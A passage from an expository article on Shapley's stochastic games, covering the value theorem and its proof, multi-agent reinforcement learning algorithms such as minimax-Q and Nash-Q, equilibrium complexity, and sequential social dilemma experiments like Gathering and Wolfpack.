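# Shapley's stochastic games and their use in multi-agent and cooperative AI

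## Shapley's 1953 model and why every such game has a value

A stochastic game models several decision-makers whose actions change the situation they face. At each stage of the game, the players observe the current state and choose actions simultaneously, and each receives a reward that depends on the state and everyone's actions. The state and actions also determine the probabilities of the next state. In a textbook example, several countries fish the same waters. The state is the size of the fish stock, the actions are the countries' quotas, and a large catch this year leaves fewer fish to breed for the next. Each player therefore has to weigh its immediate reward against the effect of its action on later states.

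Shapley defined the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953). Solan and Vieille, in *Stochastic games* (2015), call it the first general dynamic model of a game. Computer scientists often call it a "Markov game", the name Michael Littman used when he brought it into reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error) in 1994. Researchers who study cooperation among AI agents adopted the model from reinforcement learning, and they usually apply it to many players whose interests partly agree. Shapley considered only games between two players in which whatever one wins, the other loses. He proved that every such game has a definite value to each player, and that both can secure it with a very simple kind of rule.

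### Matrix games and the minimax value

The building block is the matrix game, which two players play once. One picks a row of a table, the other simultaneously picks a column, and the column player pays the row player the number in the chosen cell. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss.

In one matrix game with two rows and two columns, the row player receives 1 for Top-Left and Bottom-Right and 0 for the other two cells. A row player who is sure to choose Top gets nothing, because the column player will choose Right. Choosing between the rows with a fair coin yields 1/2 on average against either column. The column player can also toss a fair coin, which holds the row player to an average of 1/2. A rule that gives a probability to each action is called a mixed strategy, or mix. The value of this game is 1/2, the expected payoff that the row player can guarantee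 and that the column player can keep the row player from exceeding. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem shows that every matrix game with finitely many rows and columns has a value.

When both players use mixes that secure the value, neither gains by switching alone. A set of strategies with that property, one per player, is a Nash equilibrium. The definition also applies when the players' interests are not opposed, but such a game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so in general it has no single value.

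### The game Shapley defined

Shapley's game has finitely many states, each with its own payoff matrix. In state k, the row player chooses row i, the column player chooses column j, and the column player pays the row player a(k, i, j). The game then moves to state l with probability p(l | k, i, j) and stops with the remaining probability. If it continues, the players face the matrix of state l. The stopping probability may depend on the state and on both actions, but Shapley required it to be positive in every case.

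That requirement means that the smallest stopping probability anywhere in the game, s, is positive. The chance that play survives n moves is at most (1 − s)ⁿ, so play ends with probability 1, after an average of at most 1/s moves. If no single payment exceeds M in size, the expected total lies between −M/s and M/s. But play has no fixed maximum length, so a player has infinitely many ways to plan for it, and von Neumann's theorem for finite tables does not directly apply.

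A policy (game theorists usually say "strategy") is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The probabilities may depend on the whole history of play. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, so the player uses the same probabilities whenever play returns to state k.

Later writers mostly replaced stopping with discounting, and the two come to the same thing. Suppose the game stops with the same probability s after every move. The players are certain to reach the first reward, they reach the second with probability 1 − s, the third with probability (1 − s)², and so on. Let r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on be the average rewards at each move, given that play gets that far. The expected total is then

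r₁ + (1 − s)r₂ + (1 − s)²r₃ + …

This is also the worth of an endless game to someone who multiplies rewards by a discount factor of 1 − s for each step of delay. A 1% chance of stopping is therefore equivalent to a discount factor of 0.99. The endless game's transition probabilities are those of the stopping game, conditional on play continuing. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, interpret the discount rate as either impatience or the chance that the game ends suddenly. They add that Shapley had already covered stopping probabilities that vary with the state and the actions.

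Shapley's model includes two familiar models as special cases. If play always stops after one move, the game is a matrix game. If the column player has only one action in every state, only the row player makes decisions, and the game is a Markov decision process, the standard model of single-agent reinforcement learning. Neyman points out in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* that a player also faces a Markov decision process when the opponent sticks to a fixed stationary policy, because the opponent's randomized choices then act as part of the environment's randomness.

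### The proof

Shapley's device was to suppose that the players already know what each state is worth. Take any guess v(l) for every state l. Imagine that the game ends after one move and that the row player receives, on top of the payment for that move, a lump sum v(l) for the state l that comes next (and nothing if the game has stopped). In state k the two players then face an ordinary matrix game with entries

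a(k, i, j) + Σ p(l | k, i, j) · v(l),

where the sum runs over all the states l. Call this the augmented matrix. It has a value by von Neumann's theorem. Working out that value for every state turns the old list of guesses into a new list, and the new list can serve as the next guess. Starting from zeros, the first round gives the value of a game that lasts at most one move, the second round the value of a game that lasts at most two, and so on.

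Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, lays out the proof in Shapley's notation. It begins by showing that if the payoff matrices B and C of two matrix games differ by at most d in every entry, the games' values also differ by at most d. The row player has a mixed strategy that guarantees B's value in B, and can use the same strategy in C. Each payoff in C is at most d lower than in B, so the strategy guarantees at least B's value minus d. The same argument with B and C swapped shows that B's value is at least C's value minus d.

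Suppose two lists of guesses differ by at most d for any state. The augmented matrices have the same immediate payments, and the guesses are multiplied by the probabilities of continuing, which add up to at most 1 − s. Corresponding entries therefore differ by at most (1 − s)d, and so do the new guesses. A map that shrinks differences in this way is called a contraction. Sorin, in *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, reaches the same result from two simpler properties, which do not require a finite number of states: higher guesses never produce lower values, and adding a constant to all the guesses adds no more than that constant to the values.

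The gap between one round's guesses and the next is multiplied by at most 1 − s each time, so the guesses converge to a limit v*. Another round leaves v* unchanged, so v* is a fixed point. It is the only one, because two fixed points at a distance d from each other would satisfy d ≤ (1 − s)d, and since s is positive, d must be zero. The guesses therefore converge to the same v* whatever the starting guess.

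To show that v*, the solution of the equation, is also the value of the game, let the row player use, in each state, an optimal mix for the augmented matrix built from v*. First suppose that play stops after n moves and the row player then receives a bonus of v*(l), where l is the state reached. At the last move, the mix guarantees at least v*(k) from the current state k. One move earlier, the rest of the game is therefore worth at least v*, so the same augmented matrix applies and the mix gives the same guarantee. Repeating this step back to the first move shows that the row player is guaranteed at least v* from the starting state. This holds whatever policy the column player uses, including one that depends on the full history of play.

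Then take away the bonus and let play run on. Both changes matter only if the game survives n moves, which has a probability of at most (1 − s)ⁿ. The lost bonus is at most M/s, and the later payments can cost the row player at most M/s as well. In the real game the row player therefore guarantees at least

v*(k) − 2(1 − s)ⁿM/s

from a start in state k. This holds for every n, and the subtracted term goes to zero as n grows, so the guarantee is v*(k) itself. The column player has a mirror-image argument for the other side. Every such game therefore has a value from each starting state, and both players have optimal stationary policies. Remembering the past gains neither of them anything.

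In a Markov decision process, the augmented matrix has a single column, so its value is its largest entry. The same argument then yields a deterministic optimal policy. When there is an opponent, optimal play in general requires randomising.

### An example with one state

Add a chance of continuing to the small table from before:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | pays 1; play continues with probability 1/2 | pays 0; play stops |
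| **Bottom** | pays 0; play stops | pays 1; play stops |

If play continues, the players face the same table again. Let v be the value of the game. Top-Left is now worth 1 + v/2, since half the time the game starts again, while Bottom-Right is still worth 1 and the other cells 0.

In a table with positive numbers a and b on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the row player's best mix makes both columns equally costly to the column player. If p is the probability of Top, this means pa = (1 − p)b, so p is b/(a + b) and the value is ab/(a + b). Putting in the two diagonal entries gives

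v = (1 + v/2) / (2 + v/2),

which rearranges to v² + 3v − 2 = 0. The positive solution is (√17 − 3)/2, or about 0.562. The other solution is negative, and no payment in this game is.

Shapley's procedure finds the same number without algebra. Starting from a guess of 0, successive rounds give 0.5, 0.556 and 0.561. The error falls about tenfold each round because, under optimal play, the players reach a second move less than one time in ten. The proof guarantees only that the error will at least halve each round, because the smallest stopping probability is 1/2.

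The row player chooses Top with probability 0.438, down from 0.5 in the one-shot game, even though Top has become the more rewarding row. The row player needs a mix that does well against the column player's best reply. If the row player still chose each row with probability 0.5, the column player would always choose Right, and the row player would collect 0.5. Choosing Bottom more often raises the payoff against Right to 0.562. Because the game may continue, the payoff against Left is also 0.562.

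The value is also irrational, even though the game's only inputs are whole numbers and 1/2. This cannot happen in a matrix game with rational entries. Attia and Oliu-Barton recall that the value of a matrix game is always a ratio of two quantities computed from the entries by addition, subtraction and multiplication, so rational entries give a rational value. Raghavan's *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games* gives a similar example, with a discount factor of 1/2 and a value of (2√13 − 4)/3, and concludes that a finite number of arithmetic operations cannot compute the exact value of stochastic games in general. A finite number is enough for some special classes, including games in which one player alone controls the movement between states. A single linear program solves the zero-sum games of that class.

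In the remaining cases the value can be approximated, and Shapley's proof also gives a method for doing so. The method slows down as players become more patient. With a discount factor of 0.99, each round of calculation is guaranteed to shrink the error by only 1%, so it takes 459 rounds to guarantee that the error falls to a hundredth of its original size. In 2019, Attia and Oliu-Barton still called it a famous open problem whether any algorithm can compute the value in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the game's size.

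### What Shapley assumed, and the harder case of long-run averages

Shapley's theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the players' interests are exactly opposed, and that stopping or discounting makes the future count for less than the present. It also assumes that both players see the current state, since a stationary policy chooses actions based on it, but they need not see each other's past actions. Finiteness is the easiest condition to relax. Attia and Oliu-Barton note that their own formula for the discounted value extends to suitably well-behaved infinite sets of actions. Opposed interests are harder to relax because the proof replaces each augmented matrix with its value, and a matrix has no such value when interests are mixed. Raghavan credits Fink and, independently, Takahashi with showing that discounted games with mixed interests still have Nash equilibria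 in stationary policies.

Without a discount, the fixed point may no longer be unique when play never stops and the players care about their long-run average reward. The shrinking factor 1 − s becomes 1, so errors need not shrink. Sorin gives an example with one live state. Top-Right ends the contest with a reward of 0 forever after, Bottom-Left ends it with a reward of 1 forever after, and the other two cells keep play in the live state. If that state is worth c, the table of future values has c and 0 in its top row and 1 and c in its bottom row. The value of this table is c for any c between 0 and 1. Every number in that range therefore solves the equation, so solving it does not determine the state's true value.

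Stationary policies can fail as well. In a game called the Big Match, the column player picks 0 or 1 each day and the row player tries to predict it, scoring 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The first time the row player predicts 1, that day's score repeats for ever. When the discounted total is rescaled to an average per day, the value is 1/2 at every discount factor. For a discount factor of 1 − s, the row player's optimal policy is to predict 1 with probability s/(1 + s).

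As s goes to zero, this policy approaches always predicting 0, and the column player can hold that policy to a score of 0 by picking 1 every day. Giving the prediction 1 a fixed positive probability is no better, because the column player can pick 0 every day until the row player eventually predicts 1, is wrong, and scores 0 from then on. So no stationary policy guarantees a long-run average above zero. David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found in 1968 that a row player who remembers past play can get as close to 1/2 as desired, by becoming more likely to predict 1 when the column player has been picking 1 often and less likely when correct predictions of 0 have been accumulating.

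For years, researchers could prove only in special cases that games of this kind have a long-run value. Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg showed in 1976 that the discounted values (rescaled to averages, as above) approach a limit as the discount factor goes to 1, but it remained unclear whether a player could secure that limit in an endless game. Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic games have a value*, proved that both players can, to within any margin, in every zero-sum game with finitely many states and actions. They also showed that, for any margin, each player has a single policy that works in both the endless game and every finite game beyond a certain length, so the players need not know when the game will end.

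Mertens and Neyman constructed their policy using Shapley's discounted games. The row player plays an optimal stationary policy for some discount factor over a block of moves, then adjusts the discount factor based on the payoffs. It goes down after disappointing payoffs, so that immediate reward counts for more, and up after good ones. This requires a record of past rewards, which players don't need in the discounted game. Attia and Oliu-Barton stress this difference because the existence of the long-run value depends on the players being able to observe those rewards.

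## How agents learn in stochastic games, and why mixed interests make it harder

Shapley's procedure requires all the rewards and transition probabilities, but a reinforcement learning agent starts without them and has to learn from experience. In the early 1990s, the theory behind such agents was Markov decision processes, in which a single agent acts on an environment whose rules never change. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, called this view "solipsistic". It treats any other agent as part of the environment and so assumes that agent's behaviour is fixed, which is not true of an opponent that learns. Littman proposed using stochastic games instead and adapted a standard learning algorithm to the zero-sum case.

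### From Q-learning to minimax-Q

That algorithm was Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins had introduced in 1989. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. The number estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The value of a state, V(s), is its largest entry. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′, it moves the old entry part of the way towards what it has just observed:

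new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · (r + γV(s′)).

Here γ is the discount factor and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The agent doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, because more likely next states turn up more often and so affect the entry more. The estimates converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate falls slowly enough.

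Minimax-Q gives the table an entry Q(s, a, o) for every combination of state, own action and opponent's action o, so each state has its own payoff matrix. It also sets V(s) to the minimax value of that matrix instead of its largest entry. A linear program finds this value and the mix of actions that guarantees it. The matrix plays the same role as Shapley's augmented matrix, except that the agent estimates it from experience. *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Veloso, 2000) describes minimax-Q as the learning equivalent of Shapley's iteration.

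Littman started every entry at 1, with a learning rate of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. If the first move brings no reward, its entry becomes 0 × 1 + 1 × (0 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.9. The state's value stays at 1, because the agent can shift all its probability to other actions, whose entries are still 1.

The value drops only when every one of the agent's actions has a lower entry, and the size of the drop depends on which columns, or opponent's actions, those entries fall in. Suppose the agent has five actions, each with one entry of 0.9 and the rest equal to 1. If the lower entries are all in the same column, the opponent can choose that column, so the value is 0.9. If they are in five different columns, the agent can choose each action with probability 1/5 and get 0.9 only one time in five, so the value is 0.98. An ordinary Q-learner cannot tell these cases apart because it does not record the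 opponent's actions.

### The soccer experiment

Littman tested the algorithm on a small version of soccer. Two players occupy different squares of a 4-by-5 grid, and one of them has the ball. On each turn, both choose to stand still or move north, south, east or west, and the two moves take effect in random order. If a player tries to enter the other's square, the move fails and the other player ends up with the ball. Carrying the ball into the goal scores a point. There are 20 × 19 × 2 = 760 states, so minimax-Q needs a table of 19,000 entries, while Q-learning needs 3,800.

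Littman trained two policies with each algorithm, one against a random player and one against a second learner of the same kind. He trained each policy for one million steps, then froze it for testing. All four beat a random player more than 99% of the time. The harder tests were against a hand-built player with simple fixed rules and against a "challenger", a Q-learner trained specifically to beat the policy in question.

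| Policy | Games won against the hand-built player | Games won against its challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against a random player | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, trained against a random player | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning, trained against Q-learning | 76.3% | 0% |

A Q-learner did best against the hand-built player, but Littman saw from its policy that it had found, by luck, a perfect defence against that one opponent. The two Q-learners could not score against their challengers.

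The zeros follow from the rules of the game. Q-learning picks the action with the highest entry, so its policy is deterministic. Because a frozen opponent is part of the environment, the challenger faced a Markov decision process and could learn where the attacker would go from each state. It only had to stand in that square for the attacker to run into it and lose the ball. Every deterministic attack can be blocked this way, but an attacker that chooses at random between, say, standing still and moving south will sometimes get past.

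In a fair game, an optimal policy should at least break even against any challenger, but both minimax-Q policies won well under 50% of their games. Littman attributed the lower win rate to too little training. He described the other policy as only barely beatable, which understates its weakness, since it won only 37.5% of its games.

At the time he could not prove that minimax-Q converges. He and Csaba Szepesvári later worked out general conditions for convergence, which minimax-Q satisfies, as he reports in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019). The proof depends on the same shrinking of errors as Shapley's theorem, as Garrido-Merchán explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026). It also requires the opponent to keep trying all its actions, though not to play well.

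Littman had thought of these games as a generalisation of Markov decision processes. His 1994 paper cites textbooks by Guillermo Owen and J. van der Wal but nothing by Shapley. He later found that Shapley's convergence result dated from 1953, four years before Markov decision processes appeared, and he now wishes he had used the name "stochastic games".

Some researchers objected to freezing the policies before testing them, because an agent that keeps learning can drop a habit as soon as an opponent exploits it, and so may not need to randomise. Littman replied that it is reasonable to want, as people do in other branches of machine learning, a finished policy that works without further learning. He had already pointed out in 1994 that an opponent could lead a constantly adapting agent into a poor policy and then exploit it.

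Littman accepted a different criticism, that an uncooperative opponent can keep the learner away from much of the game during training, and the learner will then play those parts badly in the test. He preferred the guarantees of R-Max, a later algorithm by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz. An R-Max agent builds a model of the game and assumes the highest possible reward in any state it has rarely visited, so it explores those states. In zero-sum games, it plays near-optimally in all but a polynomial number of steps.

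### When a state has no single value

Littman's 1994 paper covers only zero-sum games and so, as he noted, leaves out cooperation. He had expected to have results on general-sum games by the next deadline, but in 2019 he still doubted that anyone could solve them in a meaningful sense.

In a small coordination game, two players each choose A or B. They get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Both choosing A is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses A with probability 1/3, which leaves the other indifferent between A and B and gives each an average of 2/3. Because the three equilibria have different payoffs, Shapley's procedure has no single value to use until someone chooses one of them.

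If ten states each contain this coordination game and the players' actions do not affect movement between them, the full game has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, equilibria in stationary policies. When actions do affect movement, the equilibrium chosen in one state changes which actions are worth taking in the states that lead to it. Bowling and Veloso conclude that players cannot wait until they have learned the values before selecting an equilibrium.

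A fixed rule for selecting an equilibrium does not repair the proof, because Shapley's argument requires that values change by no more than the entries do. Suppose that the two ways of matching give payoffs of (2, 1) and (1, 2), with player 1's payoff listed first, and that the rule selects the equilibrium with the highest total. If player 1's payoff in the first match rises to 2.01, the rule selects that match and player 1 gets 2.01. If it falls to 1.99, the rule selects the other match and player 1 gets only 1. A change of 0.02 in one entry therefore changes player 1's value by 1.01.

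Fink proved in 1964 that an equilibrium in stationary policies still exists. If the other players' stationary policies are fixed, each player faces a Markov decision process and has a set of best replies. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that there is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best reply to the others. Unlike Shapley's contraction argument, this proof allows many fixed points and gives no procedure that is sure to reach one.

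### Learning rules for general-sum games

The obvious extension of minimax-Q replaces the minimax value with the value of some kind of equilibrium. In Nash-Q, which Hu and Wellman (2003) describe in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, each agent keeps a table of payoffs for every player and updates it as if all of them will play a Nash equilibrium of the current matrix. The convergence proof requires either that every matrix that comes up during learning has an outcome that is best for everyone, or that every one has a saddle point, an equilibrium in which a player can gain only if others depart from it. The agents must also consistently select equilibria of that type. Nobody can check these conditions in advance, and Garrido-Merchán judges that they effectively limit the guarantee to cooperative and zero-sum games.

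Hu and Wellman ran experiments on two grid games that violated the conditions for guaranteed convergence. Learning still always converged in the game with one set of equilibrium Q-values, but it sometimes failed to converge in the game with three.

Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, avoided the selection problem by having the designer declare in advance whether each of the other players is a friend or a foe. The agent values a state at the largest entry in the matrix if the other player is a friend, and at the minimax value if the other player is a foe. In the coordination game, the state is worth 2 with a friend and 2/3 with a foe. The algorithm does not test whether the declaration is true.

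Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall's correlated-Q (2003) uses correlated equilibria instead. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player its own action, and no player gains by disobeying if the others obey. In the coordination game, a mediator who chooses between the two matches with a fair coin gives each player 1.5 on average. A linear program can find a correlated equilibrium, but there are even more of them to choose from. In this game, they can give a player an average of anywhere from 2/3 to 2.

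Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005), in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, found a more basic obstacle. Their example has two states and a discount factor of 3/4. Player 1 acts in state 1 and player 2 in state 2, and each can "keep", which leaves the game where it is, or "send", which moves it to the other state. The rewards are:

| | Player 1 receives | Player 2 receives |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 |
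| Player 1 sends | 0 | 3 |
| Player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 |
| Player 2 sends | 0 | 0 |

If player 1 always sends, player 2 does best by sending too. But then player 1 prefers to keep, so player 2 also prefers to keep. That makes player 1 prefer to send again. In the only stationary equilibrium, both players randomize, even though they take turns and see everything. Player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12.

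In that equilibrium, keeping and sending are both worth 4 to player 1, so player 1's own Q-values do not determine how often to send. Player 1 sends with probability 2/3 because that makes player 2 indifferent. If player 2 receives an extra reward of 1/4 whenever player 1 keeps and whenever player 2 sends, the new equilibrium has the same Q-values for both players, but player 1 sends with probability 1/2. No rule that computes a policy from the Q-values alone can therefore find the equilibrium in both games. Nash-Q and correlated-Q both use such rules. Friend-or-foe also fails here, because it settles on deterministic policies that are not an equilibrium.

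When Zinkevich and colleagues ran value iteration (repeated updating, as in Shapley's procedure) on such games, the values cycled. The policies from the cycle, taken in reverse order, form what they call a cyclic equilibrium, in which the players rotate through a fixed sequence of stationary policies and none gains by departing from it. In 26% of their largest random games with simultaneous moves, none of the methods they tried settled on a stationary equilibrium. One of those methods found a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time.

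### What memory adds

A cyclic policy follows a fixed schedule, whatever the other player has done. Policies that react to past play make far more outcomes possible. Players don't need memory to play optimally in Shapley's discounted zero-sum games, but it can help both players when their interests are mixed.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the usual example. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Repeating this game gives a stochastic game with one state. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, so it cannot respond to past play here, and the only stationary equilibrium is for both players to always defect.

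Now suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. Continued cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ) to a player and defecting is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ), so cooperation is at least as good whenever the discount factor γ is 1/3 or more. The strategy "tit-for-tat", which copies the other player's last move, also relies on memory. *Value-Set Iteration* (2025) points out that stationary policies cannot implement it and that such tactics are often necessary for the best results in general-sum games. However, if the modeller includes the previous round's actions in the state, tit-for-tat becomes a stationary policy.

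Permanent defection also remains an equilibrium, and there are many others between it and cooperation. The folk theorem of repeated games shows that, if the players are patient enough, any feasible combination of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Memory therefore makes cooperation possible but also makes it harder to select an equilibrium.

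### How hard equilibria are to compute

Finding even one equilibrium probably takes a long time in general, including when the rules are fully known. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* that finding an approximate equilibrium in stationary policies is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists, but the proof that it exists gives no quick way to find it. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, so a fast algorithm for one would give fast algorithms for all of them. Computer scientists expect that no such algorithm exists.

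Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player general-sum matrix game was already known to be PPAD-complete. A matrix game is a stochastic game with one state and a discount factor of 0, so the problem for stochastic games is at least as hard. Deng and colleagues showed that many states and endless play do not put the problem in a harder class. They constructed a function that takes the players' policies and shifts probability towards actions that would do better than the current policy. The equilibria are exactly the function's fixed points, the policies it leaves unchanged, and finding an approximate fixed point of such a function is a problem in PPAD.

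Correlated equilibria avoid this difficulty in matrix games, since a linear program finds them quickly. Coarse correlated equilibria are even easier to find, because each player must decide whether to obey before hearing its instruction. But Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that finding a coarse correlated equilibrium in stationary policies is PPAD-hard (at least as hard as any problem in PPAD), even for two players who take turns. If the instructions may also depend on the time step, an algorithm can find an equilibrium in polynomial time by working backwards from a distant final step. Agents who do not know the game can also learn such an equilibrium in polynomial time if they share a source of random numbers.

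When players take turns, only one has a choice in each state, so correlation is useless and finding a coarse correlated equilibrium reduces to finding a Nash equilibrium. This left open whether the problem is hard only because of turn-taking. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) showed that turn-taking is not the only cause, because the problem stays PPAD-hard when one player controls all movement between states. In the zero-sum case, a single linear program solves such games. If the players can instead draw one shared random number at the start and use it to coordinate all their later behaviour, simple learning rules find a coarse correlated equilibrium efficiently.

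A mediator might also give each player its complete policy before play begins, as a traffic coordinator might with self-driving cars. This is more demanding, as Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) show in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*. In their example, player 1 can stop and take 5/4, or go on to the game that pays (2, 1) or (1, 2) for a match. If a coin toss decides which match they play, player 1 gets 3/2 on average by going on, and so should go on. But if player 1 has read the whole policy, it already knows the result of the toss and will stop if the instructions lead to the payoff of 1.

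Anagnostides and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing instructions that are all worth the same to the player who receives them. This gives the first efficient algorithm for such equilibria in games of fixed length. The number of players must also be fixed, because the running time grows exponentially with it. If the mediator draws the instructions for each state independently, the problem is PPAD-hard for large numbers of players. No one knows whether a comparably efficient algorithm exists for games in which players do not see the full state, even with two players.

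### Agents that ignore the game

In practice, the most common approach is to use independent learners. Each agent runs a single-agent method on its own rewards and treats the others as part of the environment, an assumption that Littman criticised. The assumption holds exactly when the other agents keep to fixed stationary policies. When all the agents learn at once, the values each one is trying to learn change, its stored experience comes from policies the others have since abandoned, and the convergence theorem for Q-learning no longer applies.

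Independent learners can do badly even when their interests are identical. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two agents both receive the number in the cell they jointly choose:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| **1** | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Early in training, each agent's partner is still choosing at random. Against such a partner, action 0 averages −3.33, action 1 averages −4.67 and action 2 averages 1.33. Both agents therefore come to choose action 2 and receive 4, although 10 was available. Neither can do better by changing only its own action, so this is an equilibrium.

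*Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) gives a method by which independent agents that observe only their own payoffs reach an equilibrium in zero-sum games and in games where all agents share the same rewards. However, an equilibrium of a shared-reward game may be a poor one. For general-sum games, no learning rule in which each agent knows only its own payoffs converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

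## Sequential social dilemmas: cooperation as a learned policy

Independent learners have no guarantees in general-sum games, but researchers can still run them and record what happens. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) did this in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, using games where individual players can gain by acting against the common interest. They first had to define cooperation for agents that can only take simple actions such as stepping forward or turning left.

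### Greed and fear

They started from a matrix game in which each of two players cooperates or defects. Each gets R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

- R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
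- R > S, so mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
- 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation also beats an even chance of exploiting and being exploited.
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

Leibo and colleagues give payoffs for three standard examples, from which the strength of each motive follows:

| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
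| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

In Chicken, defecting earns a higher payoff than cooperating only if the other player cooperates. Against a defector, a player gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. In Stag Hunt, a player who expects the other to cooperate should also cooperate, and the only reason to defect is doubt that the other will cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

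### From actions to policies

A country fishes responsibly through many decisions over many years. It can cooperate to a greater or lesser degree, and it sees some of what other countries are doing as it goes along. Leibo and colleagues therefore treated cooperation as a property of policies rather than of single decisions. They added that players have to learn how to cooperate or defect while also learning which to do, and that either cooperation or defection may be much harder to learn than the other.

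The definition of a sequential social dilemma starts with a partially observed two-player stochastic game, in which each player sees only part of the state. Shapley assumed that both players see all of it. A player's policy depends only on that player's current observation.

The researcher then chooses a measure of behaviour, such as how often a policy attacks, and sets two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperators and policies above the upper one as defectors. Because cooperation comes in degrees, policies between the thresholds count as neither. If the thresholds were 2 and 10 attacks per 100 steps, a policy with 5 would fall in this middle range.

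Finally, the researcher draws a cooperative policy and a defecting policy for each player, plays the four possible pairings and records the rewards. Averages over many draws give estimates of R, P, S and T, which form an empirical payoff matrix. The game is a sequential social dilemma if these payoffs meet the conditions above for at least one starting state. Strictly, the label applies to the game together with the two sets of policies, so the same game might not qualify under a different measure of behaviour.

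### Gathering and Wolfpack

The 2017 experiments used two grid games with episodes of 1,000 steps. Each agent had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that replaces the table in Q-learning and so can work from images. Each agent saw 15 squares ahead and 10 to each side.

In Gathering, an apple is worth 1 and grows back after a fixed delay. Each player has a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a fixed time. A hit earns nothing, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. Leibo and colleagues varied the regrowth delay and the removal time, and trained the agents for 40 million steps. The agents fired more when apples were scarce or when removal lasted longer. These differences appeared early in training, and later changes in the rate of firing were almost always increases.

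Most of the settings that met the conditions for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which both greed and fear motivate players to defect. Greed arises because an aggressive player can collect every apple while its rival is away. Fear arises because a peaceful player facing an aggressive one gets no apples, whereas two aggressive players take turns removing each other, so each has some time alone with the apples.

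In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves hunting prey. When one touches the prey, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The agents hunted together more often when the team reward or the radius was larger. Some met first and then hunted as a pair, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

In their introduction, Leibo and colleagues call both games Prisoner's Dilemmas and argue that a payoff table would therefore represent them as the same game. But they found all three types of dilemma in Wolfpack, so this argument holds only for some settings.

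The effect of network size is better evidence that payoff tables leave something out. Agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by which behavior is harder to learn. In Gathering, aiming at a moving rival is harder than collecting apples in peace, and in Wolfpack, coordinating a hunt is harder than chasing the prey alone. They did not measure these difficulties separately, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. Still, a payoff table contains only the value of each outcome, so nobody could have predicted from it that the same change to the agents would have opposite effects in the two games.

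More patient agents, those with a higher discount factor, defected more in both games. This is consistent with the folk theorem, which says that patient players can sustain cooperation when they can punish past defection. These agents respond only to what they currently see, so they cannot retaliate for an attack that has left no trace on the screen. Even where a cooperative equilibrium exists, nothing leads independent learners to it.

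In Gathering, patient agents probably attack more because firing takes time now but lets them collect more apples later, once the rival has gone. When apples were so plentiful that one agent could not collect them all, even patient agents did not learn to attack. Leibo and colleagues offer no similar explanation for Wolfpack.

### How sound are the labels?

The researcher chooses both the measure and the thresholds. In Gathering, the measure counts every use of the beam, so a policy that fires only in self-defence could be classified as defecting.

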